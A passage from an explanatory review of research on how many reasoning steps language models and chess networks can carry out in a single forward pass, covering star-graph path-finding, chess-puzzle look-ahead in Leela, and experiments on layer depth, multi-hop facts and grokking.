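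He also doubts that the task is hard because it requires planning. In one experiment, the model had to write down the first and last node of every branch, so it didn't have to choose between branches, but it solved the task in only 4 of 80 runs. It could typically list the first nodes but couldn't match them with the last nodes of their branches. Models learned the task more easily when each branch's connections were listed in order from the start outwards, with connections from other branches in between, presumably because information in a left-to-right transformer can only move to later tokens. Star graphs may therefore test how many lookups a model can learn to chain together more than its ability to weigh up plans.

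### One depth at a time

Xu and colleagues tested how many steps ahead models can learn to look without training on easier problems first. They trained each model on graphs with one depth and one number of branches, and gave it only the correct first node to learn from. At each depth they tried graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. If a model did better than chance on any of these at three steps, they went back to the original model and trained it on four, and so on.

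| Model | Graphs in each training run | Greatest depth learned |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |

The small transformer had perfect accuracy at three steps with two to five branches, but performed at chance with four steps. Its results agree with Bachmann and Nagarajan's earlier report of complete failure wherever the two overlap, because the shortest branches in the earlier experiments had four nodes. Xu and colleagues nonetheless present the success at three steps as contradicting that report. Frydenlund's model also failed at four steps with about a thousand times as many training graphs, so a simple shortage of data is unlikely to explain the failure. The small transformer was not short of layers either, since versions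 with 16 and 32 layers did no better than the original with eight.

In the first stage of training, the models learned to name one of the nodes next to the start, which is only as accurate as guessing among those nodes. In the second stage, accuracy either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed where it was. With ten branches, the small transformer didn't complete even the first stage. This pattern fits the idea that a partly correct method scores no better than guessing.

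The results at five steps were erratic. Qwen3 32B was nearly perfect with four or five branches but at chance with two, three or ten. GPT-4o was nearly perfect with every number of branches except four. There is no obvious reason for four branches to be harder than ten, so whether a model learns the method probably depends partly on luck. Saparov and colleagues saw large differences between training runs that varied only in their random starting point. With more attempts, a model might therefore succeed at six steps.

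The table also understates the benefit of scale. GPT-4o learned the five-step problem from 100 graphs, while the small transformer failed to learn the four-step problem from 100,000. Xu and colleagues kept GPT-4o's training set small because of the cost. They concede that more data might let it solve problems with more steps, but consider this unlikely because models went abruptly from near-perfect scores to guessing.

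### GPT-5.4 without training

Xu and colleagues could test GPT-5.4 only through prompts. The table gives its skill averaged over the five branch counts. A skill of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every answer is right.

| Depth | No worked examples | Three worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

By the paper's criterion, GPT-5.4 can plan five steps ahead without examples and seven with them. At eight steps, it did no better than chance, with or without examples.

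One more right answer would have raised the first of these limits. With six steps and ten branches, GPT-5.4 got 25 of 100 graphs right without examples, one fewer than the criterion required. Guessing would give about 10, so its skill was (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.17. Over all five numbers of branches, it got 207 of 500 graphs right with six steps, where guessing would give about 138. Luck can hardly explain that difference, so a test that pooled the results would have put the limit at six or more.

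GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 also needed higher accuracy than the other models to show that they weren't guessing, because Xu and colleagues tested them on 100 graphs of each kind instead of 2,048. With two branches, the threshold was about 72% correct on 100 graphs and about 55% on 2,048.

If a task required GPT-5.4 to be right nearly every time, rather than just more often than chance, its limit would be four steps with examples and arguably three without.

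### Discovering a method and carrying it out

No model learned to solve six-step problems by training on six-step graphs, but models trained only on five-step graphs could solve some deeper ones. Qwen3 32B stayed above chance up to eight steps, three beyond its training depth. Xu and colleagues also give eight as the overall limit, although they report that GPT-4o managed four steps beyond its training depth, which would make nine.

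The networks could therefore carry out a computation that they could not learn directly. Xu and colleagues distinguish between discovering a method and executing it. Training at six steps fails because the model has to find the whole chain of lookups by chance before it gets any useful feedback. Training at five steps sometimes succeeds, and a model that has found the method can then repeat the same lookup a few more times.

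Written reasoning removes most of the difficulty. The language models that solved twenty-step graphs after 20 updates had trained on the written path back from the target, which included every intermediate node, so each forward pass required only one lookup. The small transformer also learned to solve most of these problems when the path was written out, but it failed on some graphs with many branches.

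The researchers then gradually removed the written steps, as in the multiplication experiments. The small transformer reached six steps in a single pass on graphs with two branches, twice the depth it had reached by itself. It still reached only three steps on graphs with three or more branches. Eight layers are therefore enough for at least six steps on the simplest graphs, but a network this small may not manage that on more complicated ones.

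After fine-tuning on five-step graphs, GPT-4o did better at six to eight steps than it had with any prompt. GPT-5.4 might improve in the same way if someone could fine-tune it.

### Signs of tracing back from the target

To see how the small transformer solved the task, Xu and colleagues measured which connections its last token attended to. Whenever the model had failed to learn the task, the branch with the target received the share expected if attention were spread evenly, which is a quarter for a graph with four branches. When the model had learned graphs with three to five branches, that branch received a much larger share. With four or five branches, the last token attended to the target in the early layers and to connections closer and closer to the start in later ones.

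Graphs with two branches were an exception. The model solved them at three steps with its attention spread evenly. Xu and colleagues suggest that it may follow one branch outwards and choose the other if the first doesn't lead to the target.

Attention patterns show where information could have come from, but not whether the answer depended on it. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) present stronger evidence from a similar network in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. They trained a six-layer transformer to find paths through random trees with 16 nodes, and it got 99.7% of new paths right. In their account, the first layer joins the two nodes of each connection, and each of the other five layers climbs one level from the target towards the root.

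They tested this by replacing a layer's attention output with its output for a different tree that had the same node at the level the layer was supposed to have reached. If the layer only found that node, the replacement should not hurt performance, and for paths of up to five steps the model performed almost as well as before. For longer paths, the model also traced back from other nodes in parallel, at other tokens, and joined the pieces at the end. The model was trained on trees with paths of many lengths, so it had easier problems to learn from, as Frydenlund's explanation requires.

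Xu and colleagues have no such evidence from inside the large language models, but the models' mistakes suggest the same thing. Suppose the branch in the example had a fourth node, 11, after 8, and 11 were the target. A model that had learned on three-node branches to go back exactly two lookups would answer 1, which is on the right branch but one step short of the correct answer. Of Qwen2.5 7B's mistakes, 95% were on the right branch in this way. Models that had not learned the task never made such mistakes.

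After training on one depth, the larger models were also nearly perfect on shorter branches. They can't simply be doing a fixed number of lookups, because that would have taken them past the answer on those branches. They also made a smaller share of their mistakes on the correct branch than the smaller models did. Xu and colleagues suspect that the larger models had learned several methods at once.

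The scoring handles these mistakes poorly. A model that always finds the right branch but stops one node short gets every answer wrong, which is worse than guessing. It therefore appears to have no ability at that depth, even though it has done nearly all the lookups.

### How far the limit applies

Xu and colleagues conclude that models may have to write out complex plans, which would help people monitor the models' reasoning. This conclusion depends on whether other kinds of planning are as hard to learn as star graphs of a single depth.

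Ordinary training probably helps models learn to look ahead more than training on graphs of a single depth does. Textbooks, programs and puzzles contain both short and long chains of reasoning, and Saparov and colleagues' model learned to look 20 steps ahead from a mixture of short and long problems. But they designed that mixture with great care, and most ordinary text isn't about graphs. GPT-5.4's results don't settle the matter because OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data, which may have included path-finding problems of many lengths. For the same reason, its limit can't be compared directly with the limits of models that had to discover the method from graphs of one depth.

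Path-finding can also be much easier when the model has memorised the graph in training than when the graph is in the prompt. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained a transformer on the individual connections of one very large star graph until it had memorised them. They also trained it on the full paths to some of the branch ends. When given the end of another branch, the model could write the path from the centre, including the difficult first node, although it had seen the connections on that path only one at a time.

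The model had apparently learned similar vectors for nodes on the same branch. It could find the first node by checking which candidate's vector was closest to the target's, without tracing the branch link by link. If so, a correct answer on a long path doesn't show that the model completed many steps in sequence. The researchers don't know why training produces this arrangement, and they have tested only artificial tasks.

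Star graphs lack most of what helps people plan. Their nodes are random numbers, so nothing about a node suggests where it leads, whereas a chess player can often dismiss a move at a glance. Xu and colleagues see this as a strength, because models have no clues to exploit instead of planning. Frydenlund warns against drawing conclusions about other kinds of search from this task, since some of its difficulties may be specific to it. Saparov and colleagues got similar results when they translated graphs directly into sentences such as "If Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur" and had the model name the next step of a proof, but the model still had only the connections to use.

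A different test gives some support for a limit of this size. Detkov and colleagues put chains of facts about invented names in the prompt. The best of their three models did well on short chains but was usually wrong when a chain required six lookups, which is about the number needed for seven steps in a star graph. Neither that model nor GPT-5.4 was specially trained for its task.

The newest model Xu and colleagues tested was GPT-5.4, from March 2026. Its successor, GPT-5.5, did far better on nested arithmetic, though hidden reasoning may have helped. Seven steps may therefore already be too low an estimate for current models.

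## Chess puzzles and other game positions answered without analysis

Chess puzzles are closer than star graphs to the kind of planning people do, because they offer clues and involve an opponent. Chess programs can also work out the best move and how long the win takes, so the answers are known.

In a mate in N, the player to move can force checkmate in N moves. The opponent replies to each move except the last, so the solution is N + (N − 1) = 2N − 1 plies long. That is one ply for a mate in one, three for a mate in two and five for a mate in three.

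### Searching 27,000 lines or 18

A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves on average, according to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). In a mate in two, the player has about 30 possible first moves, the opponent has about 30 replies to each, and the player has about 30 moves after each reply, which makes 30³ = 27,000 lines. A mate in three has 30⁵, or about 24 million.

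To check for mate at the end of each line, the solver must determine whether the king is under attack and whether any reply would save it. The solver must then combine the results, because a first move works only if there is a mating move after every possible reply. Even a mate in one, whose solution is one ply long, therefore takes more than one step of reasoning.

The lines don't depend on each other, so a network could in principle examine them all at once. It would then need to work through only three plies in sequence, plus the final checks. But it would also have to keep thousands of positions separate, so chess tests a network's width as well as its depth.

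Forcing moves make the search much smaller. A check attacks the king, so the opponent must respond to it and often has only one or two legal moves. If the player has three possible checks, the opponent has two replies to each, and the player then has three checks again, there are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 lines to search. A solver that considers only checks will miss solutions that begin with a quiet move, but it will solve many puzzles with little work.

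Familiar patterns can reduce the work further. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a mate in two in which White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. A player who has seen this sacrifice before may play it without calculating.

Most tests also let the solver play the solution one move at a time. After the first move of a mate in two, the solver sees the position with the opponent's reply and has to find a mate in one, so only the first move requires looking three plies ahead.

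### Illegal moves and misread boards

Many language models fail chess puzzles by choosing illegal moves. In March 2024, Kagi's *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) tested models on 1,000 puzzles, with each board written as a short line of text. A forum post, *Each LLM is given the same 1000 chess puzzles to solve*, reproduces the results. GPT-4 Turbo solved 22.9% of the puzzles and made illegal moves in 16.3%. Claude 3 Opus solved 7.2% and made illegal moves in 46.4%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 2.3% and made illegal moves in 68.3%. The weaker models' scores are therefore poor evidence of how far they could look ahead.

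*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) tested several small models on mates in one, two and three. It reported legal moves and correct moves separately, which distinguishes breaking the rules from missing the best move. RedPajama 3B, a general language model, gave a legal move in 19% of positions and the best move in about 1%. ChessGPT, a version of the same model with further training on chess games and writing about chess, gave a legal move in 84% and the best move in 28%. ChessGPT was therefore right in about a third of the positions where its move was legal, and most of its errors were legal moves.

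Tang also connected the models to a chess program that rejected illegal or weak moves, explained why and let the model try again, up to ten times per position. RedPajama then produced at least one legal move in 95% of positions but found a correct one in only 21%.

A model can misread the board and still make a legal move, for example if it overlooks a piece that guards a square. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models read the board by naming a square, sometimes an empty one, and asking which piece stood there and where it could go. Models that reasoned in writing, such as OpenAI's o3, made almost no mistakes, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did fairly well. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives models 500 impossible positions, such as boards with two white kings, and counts how often they refuse to evaluate them. Neither test requires looking ahead, so if a model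 passes both and still fails puzzles, a lack of lookahead becomes a more likely explanation.

Some chess puzzles are poor tests of multi-step reasoning because a model can find the right move without looking far ahead. For example, if the opponent has left a queen undefended, taking it is usually right. Epoch AI, a research organisation, excludes such positions from its chess benchmark, along with positions where the best move captures a more valuable piece with a less valuable one.

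### A position or a list of moves

A prompt can describe the current position or list the game's moves so far. With a list, the model has to work out where every piece stands, which is a state-tracking problem like the one with the cups. However, a list of moves resembles game records that models may have read in training, and each move names the square where a piece lands, which should make the pieces easier to track.

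GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues a text, solved 66.5% of 10,000 puzzles when Ruoss and colleagues gave it the full record of the game leading up to each one. The chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 2.3% of Kagi's puzzles from board descriptions. The format can't explain the whole difference, since the puzzles and the models' training also differed. Still, a test that uses only one format could badly underestimate a model's ability.

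Willison (2024) also describes experiments by the blogger Dynomight, who asked GPT-4o to repeat all the previous moves before adding its own. This greatly improved its play, as did three worked examples in the prompt. The repeated moves contain no analysis or new information, so this resembles Greenblatt's finding that models did better on maths problems when the prompt repeated the question. But GPT-4o wrote the repeated moves itself, which gave it many more forward passes before it produced its move.

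Liu and colleagues tested models both with the position shown and in a Blindfold mode, where models received the moves as a conversation. These conversations averaged 47 turns in one of the tests. Most models did better when they were shown the position, but o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still played competently in Blindfold mode. Models could analyse in writing in this mode, so the results don't show whether they could reconstruct the board in a single pass.

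### Direct answers and the length of the mate

*ChessArena* also has a Bullet mode, in which a model must give its move immediately. Nearly all the models played poorly in this mode, and most did best in the modes that allowed reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that banning written reasoning severely weakens play. But part of the drop may come from the format, because the mode rejects any answer that contains reasoning. Whole-game results also can't show how many plies ahead a model looked.

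The puzzles that Tang used have known lengths. There were 100 mates in one, 100 mates in two and 100 mates in three, and the models had to find every move of the solution. The published scores combine all three lengths, but they can be compared with what a model would score if it could find only mates in one. The puzzles contain 600 positions in which the model has to move. These are 300 mates in one, 200 mates in two and 100 mates in three, because each longer puzzle also includes the shorter mates. A model that could find only mates in one would get 50% of the positions right and solve 33% of the puzzles.

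ChessGPT got 28% of the positions right and solved 16% of the puzzles, so it may not have looked beyond the next ply. Tang also trained a much smaller network, KinGPT, only on chess positions and their best moves. Its best version, with 25 million parameters, got about 85% of the positions right and solved about 75% of the puzzles. Even if it solved every mate in one and mate in two, it must also have solved more than 20 of the 100 mates in three. It found the first move of these mates without writing any analysis, but it wrote each move one character at a time, which took a few forward passes per move.

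ChessGPT's developers had reported a much higher score of 71.4% on mates in one when they told the model how good the position was. Without this hint, it scored 26.5%. In Tang's test, a similar hint raised the score only from 28% to 30.5%. A lower score is not surprising, because half of Tang's positions require a longer mate. If all of ChessGPT's correct answers with the hint were immediate mates, it found 61% of those. But the longer mates don't explain why the hint made so little difference, and Tang suspects that the model is sensitive to the wording of the prompt or the difficulty of the puzzles.

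Larger models do far better when they can reason. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 chose the right first move in 96% of mate-in-one puzzles and 96% of mate-in-two puzzles, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 84% of each. These aren't direct answers, because according to Tang, the commercial models in this comparison typically wrote about 100 times as much text as C1-4B, a small model from the same paper that explains its moves.

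Brief searches of research papers and the web in October 2026 found no chess puzzle scores for frontier models with reasoning switched off, either by length of mate or by puzzle rating. Such results may exist, and the searches did not cover other games with problems of a known length, such as shogi. *Can Large Language Models Play Games?* (2024) describes a set of 100 puzzles for each length from mate in three to mate in eight. Researchers could easily give the same puzzles to a current model and require it to answer immediately.

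### Strong play without a search

Networks built for chess provide much better evidence of what a forward pass can do. Chess engines normally combine a network with a search program that tries thousands of continuations. Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a transformer could play without the search. They took 10 million games from Lichess, a chess website, and used the engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This gave them 15 billion examples. They trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates.

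The researchers compared it with other systems on the same 10,000 puzzles they gave to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. They counted a puzzle as solved only if the system found every move.

| System | How it chooses a move | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | One pass for each legal move | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network | One pass for each legal move | 95.9% |
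| Leela Chess Zero, policy network | One pass | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | One pass | 56.1% |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | 400 simulations | 99.6% |

AlphaZero is an engine from Google DeepMind, and Leela Chess Zero is an open project based on the same ideas. A policy network gives each move in a position a probability, and a value network estimates who will win.

Systems that run one pass for each legal move have an advantage over a model that must answer in a single pass, because the surrounding program tries out the first ply and the network only has to judge the resulting position. In a mate in two, this leaves the network two of the three plies to work out. The passes don't exchange information, so running several of them allows no more sequential steps than running one.

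Rating every move separately seems to help. In smaller experiments with 9 million parameters, a network that did this solved 83.3% of puzzles, while one that named its move directly solved 65.7%. The first network had about 30 times as many training examples, but when Ruoss and colleagues gave both the same number, it was still about 250 Elo points stronger. A player with a 200-point lead scores about three quarters of the available points. They suggest that the direct version did worse because its training data contained only the best moves, with no information about how bad the others were.

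Only 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so memorised positions can't explain the puzzle scores. The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs.

Stockfish's estimates treat every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so the network never learned to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five. In winning positions, it sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. So in these games, when the network's five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, the researchers had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them. The network is thus good at recognising that a position is winning, which doesn't necessarily require calculating the whole mate.

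### The rook move two plies later

Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves inside Leela's policy network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and attention can carry information between any two squares. Using one forward pass per position, it is rated over 2600 on Lichess.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. Simple rules of thumb were least likely to be enough for these puzzles. For activation patching, they made a small change to each board, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They copied vectors from Leela's run on the altered board into its run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much less likely the right move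 became.

In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, the altered square had the largest effect in the early layers. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, where the rook gives mate on the third ply. In the late layers, it was g6, where the knight lands on the first ply. The whole set of puzzles showed the same pattern. In layer 10, replacing the vector at the third ply's destination would lower the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%, on average. Replacing the vector at the most influential unrelated square would lower it only to about 37%.

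Information about the third ply also has to reach the square where the network computes the first ply. Jenner and colleagues found that one part of the attention in layer 12, with 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections between squares, often carries it there. In more than 10% of puzzles, cutting only the connection from the third ply's destination square to the first ply's lowered the probability of the right move from 50% to 18% or less. Cutting the other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

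Other parts of the attention follow the movements of particular pieces, such as the squares that a knight or a rook can reach. When a rook was due to move on the third ply, the researchers blocked the rook parts from carrying information out of its destination square. The network could still use information about the rook's move to that square, but not about what the rook would do afterwards. In 60% of puzzles, this reduced the probability the network gave to the right move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. Blocking the parts for other pieces had little effect.

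A probe could read the destination square of the third ply from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% from a copy of the network with random weights.

These results show that Leela uses information about a move two plies later, at least in some positions. They don't show how often it does this in ordinary games, because the researchers chose difficult puzzles that Leela had solved. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent replied by moving to the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

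### Five plies, seven plies and the question of patterns

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests for look-ahead to puzzles with longer solutions. The fifth ply, the player's third move, had a measurable effect on Leela's choice in most kinds of puzzle. The seventh ply had a small effect, and a probe could decode it from Leela only slightly better than from a random network. Cruz concludes that seven plies, the length of a mate in four, is near the limit of how far Leela can look ahead.

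Leela also seems to consider more than one line. Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which the network was roughly undecided between two first moves, each with its own continuation. Replacing the vector at the third ply's destination in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. A player would naturally change plans in this way after finding that one no longer works.

However, Cruz says that the experiments can't settle whether Leela is planning or recognising sophisticated patterns. Leela might have learned the knight sacrifice as a single pattern that includes an open path for the rook to h4. Disturbing the information at h4 would then spoil the pattern and stop Leela from recommending the knight move, even if it had never worked through the three plies in order. The experiment with the rook's later moves is harder to explain this way, because it blocked only the consequences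 of a move that hadn't happened yet. It is also harder to explain why the same part of layer 12 can link plies 1 and 3, or 5 and 1, or 7 and 1, depending on the captures, although a general pattern could also apply at several points in a line.

Information about the seventh ply therefore doesn't imply that Leela carried out seven steps in sequence, and some evidence suggests that many puzzles require little sequential computation. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. A network with only two layers, probably too few for a long calculation, still solved 54.7% of puzzles, compared with 81.3% for one with 16. Both networks rated each legal move separately, so neither had to find the first ply itself.

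Tang argues that pattern matching largely explains the puzzle scores of chess-trained language models. KinGPT, which can only suggest chess moves, beat the 3-billion-parameter ChessGPT on mate puzzles and C1-4B on 20 types of puzzle. A version trained on 13 million puzzle positions got about 82% of the test positions right, while a version trained on Stockfish's games against itself got about 2%. But the second version trained on only 55,000 positions, so the gap could be due to the kind of data, the amount, or both. The scores also don't rule out lookahead inside KinGPT. A small network can beat a larger one by calculating better, and nobody has examined KinGPT's layers as researchers have examined Leela's.

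### Solutions that the last layers discard

A network may choose a wrong move even when it can look far enough ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela's policy network to see which move it would have chosen after each layer. In one mate-in-two puzzle, it first favoured queen moves, then captures, checks and a quiet rook move, before settling on the winning knight sacrifice in its final output.

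In other puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle or late layer but then dropped from first place. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved, using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

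Because the network has 15 layers, it has many chances to rank the right move highly by accident. The researchers therefore repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found the same signs of lookahead. The third ply's destination again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one mate in two, the right move had a final probability of 5.8%, and cutting the single connection in layer 12 reduced it to 1.0%. Leela evidently used information about the third ply but still chose another move.

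Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers bias Leela toward safe moves, which are usually sensible in ordinary games but often wrong in puzzles. Most of the forgotten puzzles (87%) required a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. To test this, the researchers changed the vectors in a late layer to make the opponent's threats influence the network's choice less. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Its score on the 10,000 general puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, and random changes of the same size helped much less.

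Besides restoring solutions that the network had already found, the change solved 34% of the general puzzles that Leela had not got right at any layer. Making a network favor riskier moves should help on puzzles that reward sacrifices, whether or not it has calculated the result, so the 71.7% probably includes some moves that Leela had never worked out. The probes and the cut connection are better evidence that Leela had looked ahead in these positions.

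## Whether layers, parameters or training data buy more steps

Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks with 2 and 16 layers had the same number of parameters, so the deeper network's higher puzzle score probably came from its shape. Comparisons between language models are rarely this well controlled, because a larger model usually has more layers, wider vectors and often more training data. To separate these factors, researchers train small models from scratch and change one thing at a time.

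### Four layers or twenty

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated school maths problems that take a known number of operations. The arithmetic in a problem might be X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, with Y as the answer to find. They trained models with the GPT-2 design in two sizes, the larger with about twice as many parameters. Within each size, they made the layers narrower as they added more, which kept the number of parameters about the same. The table gives average accuracy over all their tests.

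| Layers | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.2% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| 12 | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| 16 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 94.7% |

Going from four layers to eight raised accuracy by about 20 points, while doubling the parameters never changed it by more than four points. Layers beyond the eighth added much less. The advantage of more layers was greatest on problems longer than any in training. In one test with 32 operations, a 20-layer model got 87% right, while a 4-layer model with more parameters got 27% right.

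The models got these scores by writing out their solutions rather than answering directly, but they did the planning without writing it down. They nearly always wrote only the steps they needed, so in the example they would not calculate E. Using probes, the researchers found that by the end of the question, a model had already worked out which quantities the answer depended on. Early layers identified mainly the quantities that the answer used directly, and later layers did better on those further back in the chain. Shallow models probably did worse because they had too few layers to trace long chains. However, Ye and colleagues warn that a chain doesn't need one layer per link, since one layer may be able to trace several links.

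### Ten times the questions for one more hop

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much training data a model needs to answer questions without written reasoning. They invented 500 people in five groups of 100 and gave each person 20 relations, such as a teacher and an instructor. The relations link people in one group to people in the next. An example of a two-hop question is "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?"

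Each question starts from one of the same 100 people, so there are 100 × 20ᵏ possible questions with k hops. The researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model on all the individual facts and some of the questions, then tested it on other questions. They counted the task as learned if accuracy exceeded 80%.

| Hops | Possible questions | Smallest successful training set | Accuracy | Largest unsuccessful training set |
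|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% | none tested |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 100,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

Each extra hop took ten times as many training questions. If this continued, five hops would take 20 million and six would take 200 million. But the researchers tested only a few amounts of data, so the requirement could be anywhere between 100,000 and 200,000 questions for three hops and between one and two million for four. The fourth hop could therefore have multiplied it by anything from 5 to 20. In a smaller version with 250 people and ten relations each, the model needed 4,000, 20,000 and 80,000 questions, so the requirement grew only four- or fivefold per hop.

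Yao and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to the number of ways to combine relations. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, 400 combinations remained, the same number as for two hops, and the model then learned the task from 20,000 questions. This doesn't fully separate the effect of the number of combinations from that of chain length, because the model could have memorised where the two fixed relations lead from each of the 100 starting people, replacing two lookups with one.

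The order of training also mattered. The model learned four-hop questions perfectly when the researchers trained it first on 32,000 two-hop questions, then added 100,000 three-hop questions and finally 100,000 four-hop questions, for a total of 232,000. Without the easier questions, it needed two million four-hop questions, and it still needed that many when the researchers mixed all three kinds from the start. Saparov and colleagues' graph-search model had learned from an unordered mixture, so mixing in easier problems may be enough for some tasks but not others.

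### How many layers a hop takes

Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with shallower models to find out how many layers were needed. They used the smaller set of people and the amounts of data that had been enough for a 12-layer model.

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

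The model needed three layers to exceed 90% on two hops, four layers on three hops and five on four hops. Layer width stayed the same, so the shallower models also had fewer parameters. This comparison therefore isolates depth less well than the one by Ye and colleagues. A shallower model might also have exceeded 90% with more training data.

Activation patching in the 12-layer model gives some evidence that depth itself mattered. On four-hop questions, replacing the vector for the first bridge entity had the strongest effect in the first layer, and replacing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3. Later bridge entities mattered in later layers. So the model took the steps in order, all at the last token before the answer.

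Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L for k hops,

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where p is the number of bits per number, d is the width of the vectors and H is the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer's attention that work in parallel. The proof assumes that the pattern of attention doesn't depend on which person the question is about.

The bound depends on how much information the network's vectors can hold. A network can combine swaps of four cups in pairs because each result is a list of four positions. But if it combined "teacher" and "instructor" before reading Jennifer's name, it would have to store a result for every person the question might be about. As chains get longer, there can be more possible results than the vectors can hold.

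For the 12-layer model, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The formula therefore doesn't rule out a single layer handling chains of up to about a million hops. It proves that, at a fixed width, depth must eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops, but it doesn't explain why the models needed about one more layer per hop.

Once a model had enough layers, adding more did not reduce the data it needed. GPT-2 Medium and Large have two and three times as many layers as the original model, and their layers are wider. Trained on 40,000 four-hop questions about the smaller set of people, the three models scored 9%, 10% and 11%. Trained on 80,000, they all scored at least 96%.

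### Training long after the examples are learned

Yao and colleagues stopped training after 20,000 to 40,000 updates. Their models might have needed fewer questions if training had lasted longer, because models sometimes learn to combine facts long after memorising their training examples, which researchers call grokking.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-layer model trained on about 40,000 invented facts and several times as many two-hop combinations of them. After 14,000 updates, the model got over 99% of its training examples right but at most 9% of new combinations. Its accuracy on new combinations approached 100% only after roughly 700,000 updates, about 50 times as many.

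The researchers explain the delay by comparing how much each method has to store. They used about 38,000 of the individual facts in combinations, and the training data contained 7.2 combined facts for each of these. Memorising both the individual and the combined facts would mean storing about 312,000 facts. A model that looks up one fact in its early layers and the next in its later layers stores each individual fact at most twice, for a total of up to 76,000. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training slowly shifts the model towards the method that stores less.

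If this explanation is right, a higher ratio of combined to individual facts should speed up learning, and it did. With 18 combined facts per individual fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished learning its training examples. Increasing the number of people while keeping the ratio fixed had no such effect. Wang, Yue and colleagues conclude that the ratio matters rather than the amount of data.

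This doesn't contradict the results of Yao and colleagues, who kept the number of individual facts fixed, so that adding questions also raised the ratio. But the effect of the ratio is hard to separate from that of coverage, the share of possible combinations that appear in the training data. In the experiment with 18 combined facts per individual fact, each fact could be followed by about 19 others on average, so the training data contained roughly 95% of all possible combinations. Ordinary text probably contains a tiny share of the possible combinations of its facts.

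Late improvement doesn't prove that a model is reasoning step by step either. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), a study of looped transformers, reports that a model can grok without using the two-step method and can also acquire the method without grokking.

### Practice with particular facts

Much like the small transformer of Zhang and colleagues, the model that Wang, Yue and colleagues trained could not combine facts that had appeared only on their own in training, even after two million updates. It stored a second copy of a fact in its later layers only if the fact had appeared as the second step of a training example.

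The same kind of model did much better at comparing two people, for example by age, and could do so even when their ages had never appeared in a training comparison. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the model can do both in the same early layers and doesn't need a second copy of the facts. Training on comparisons therefore carried over to any pair of facts, unlike training on chains, which helped only with facts that had appeared in chains.

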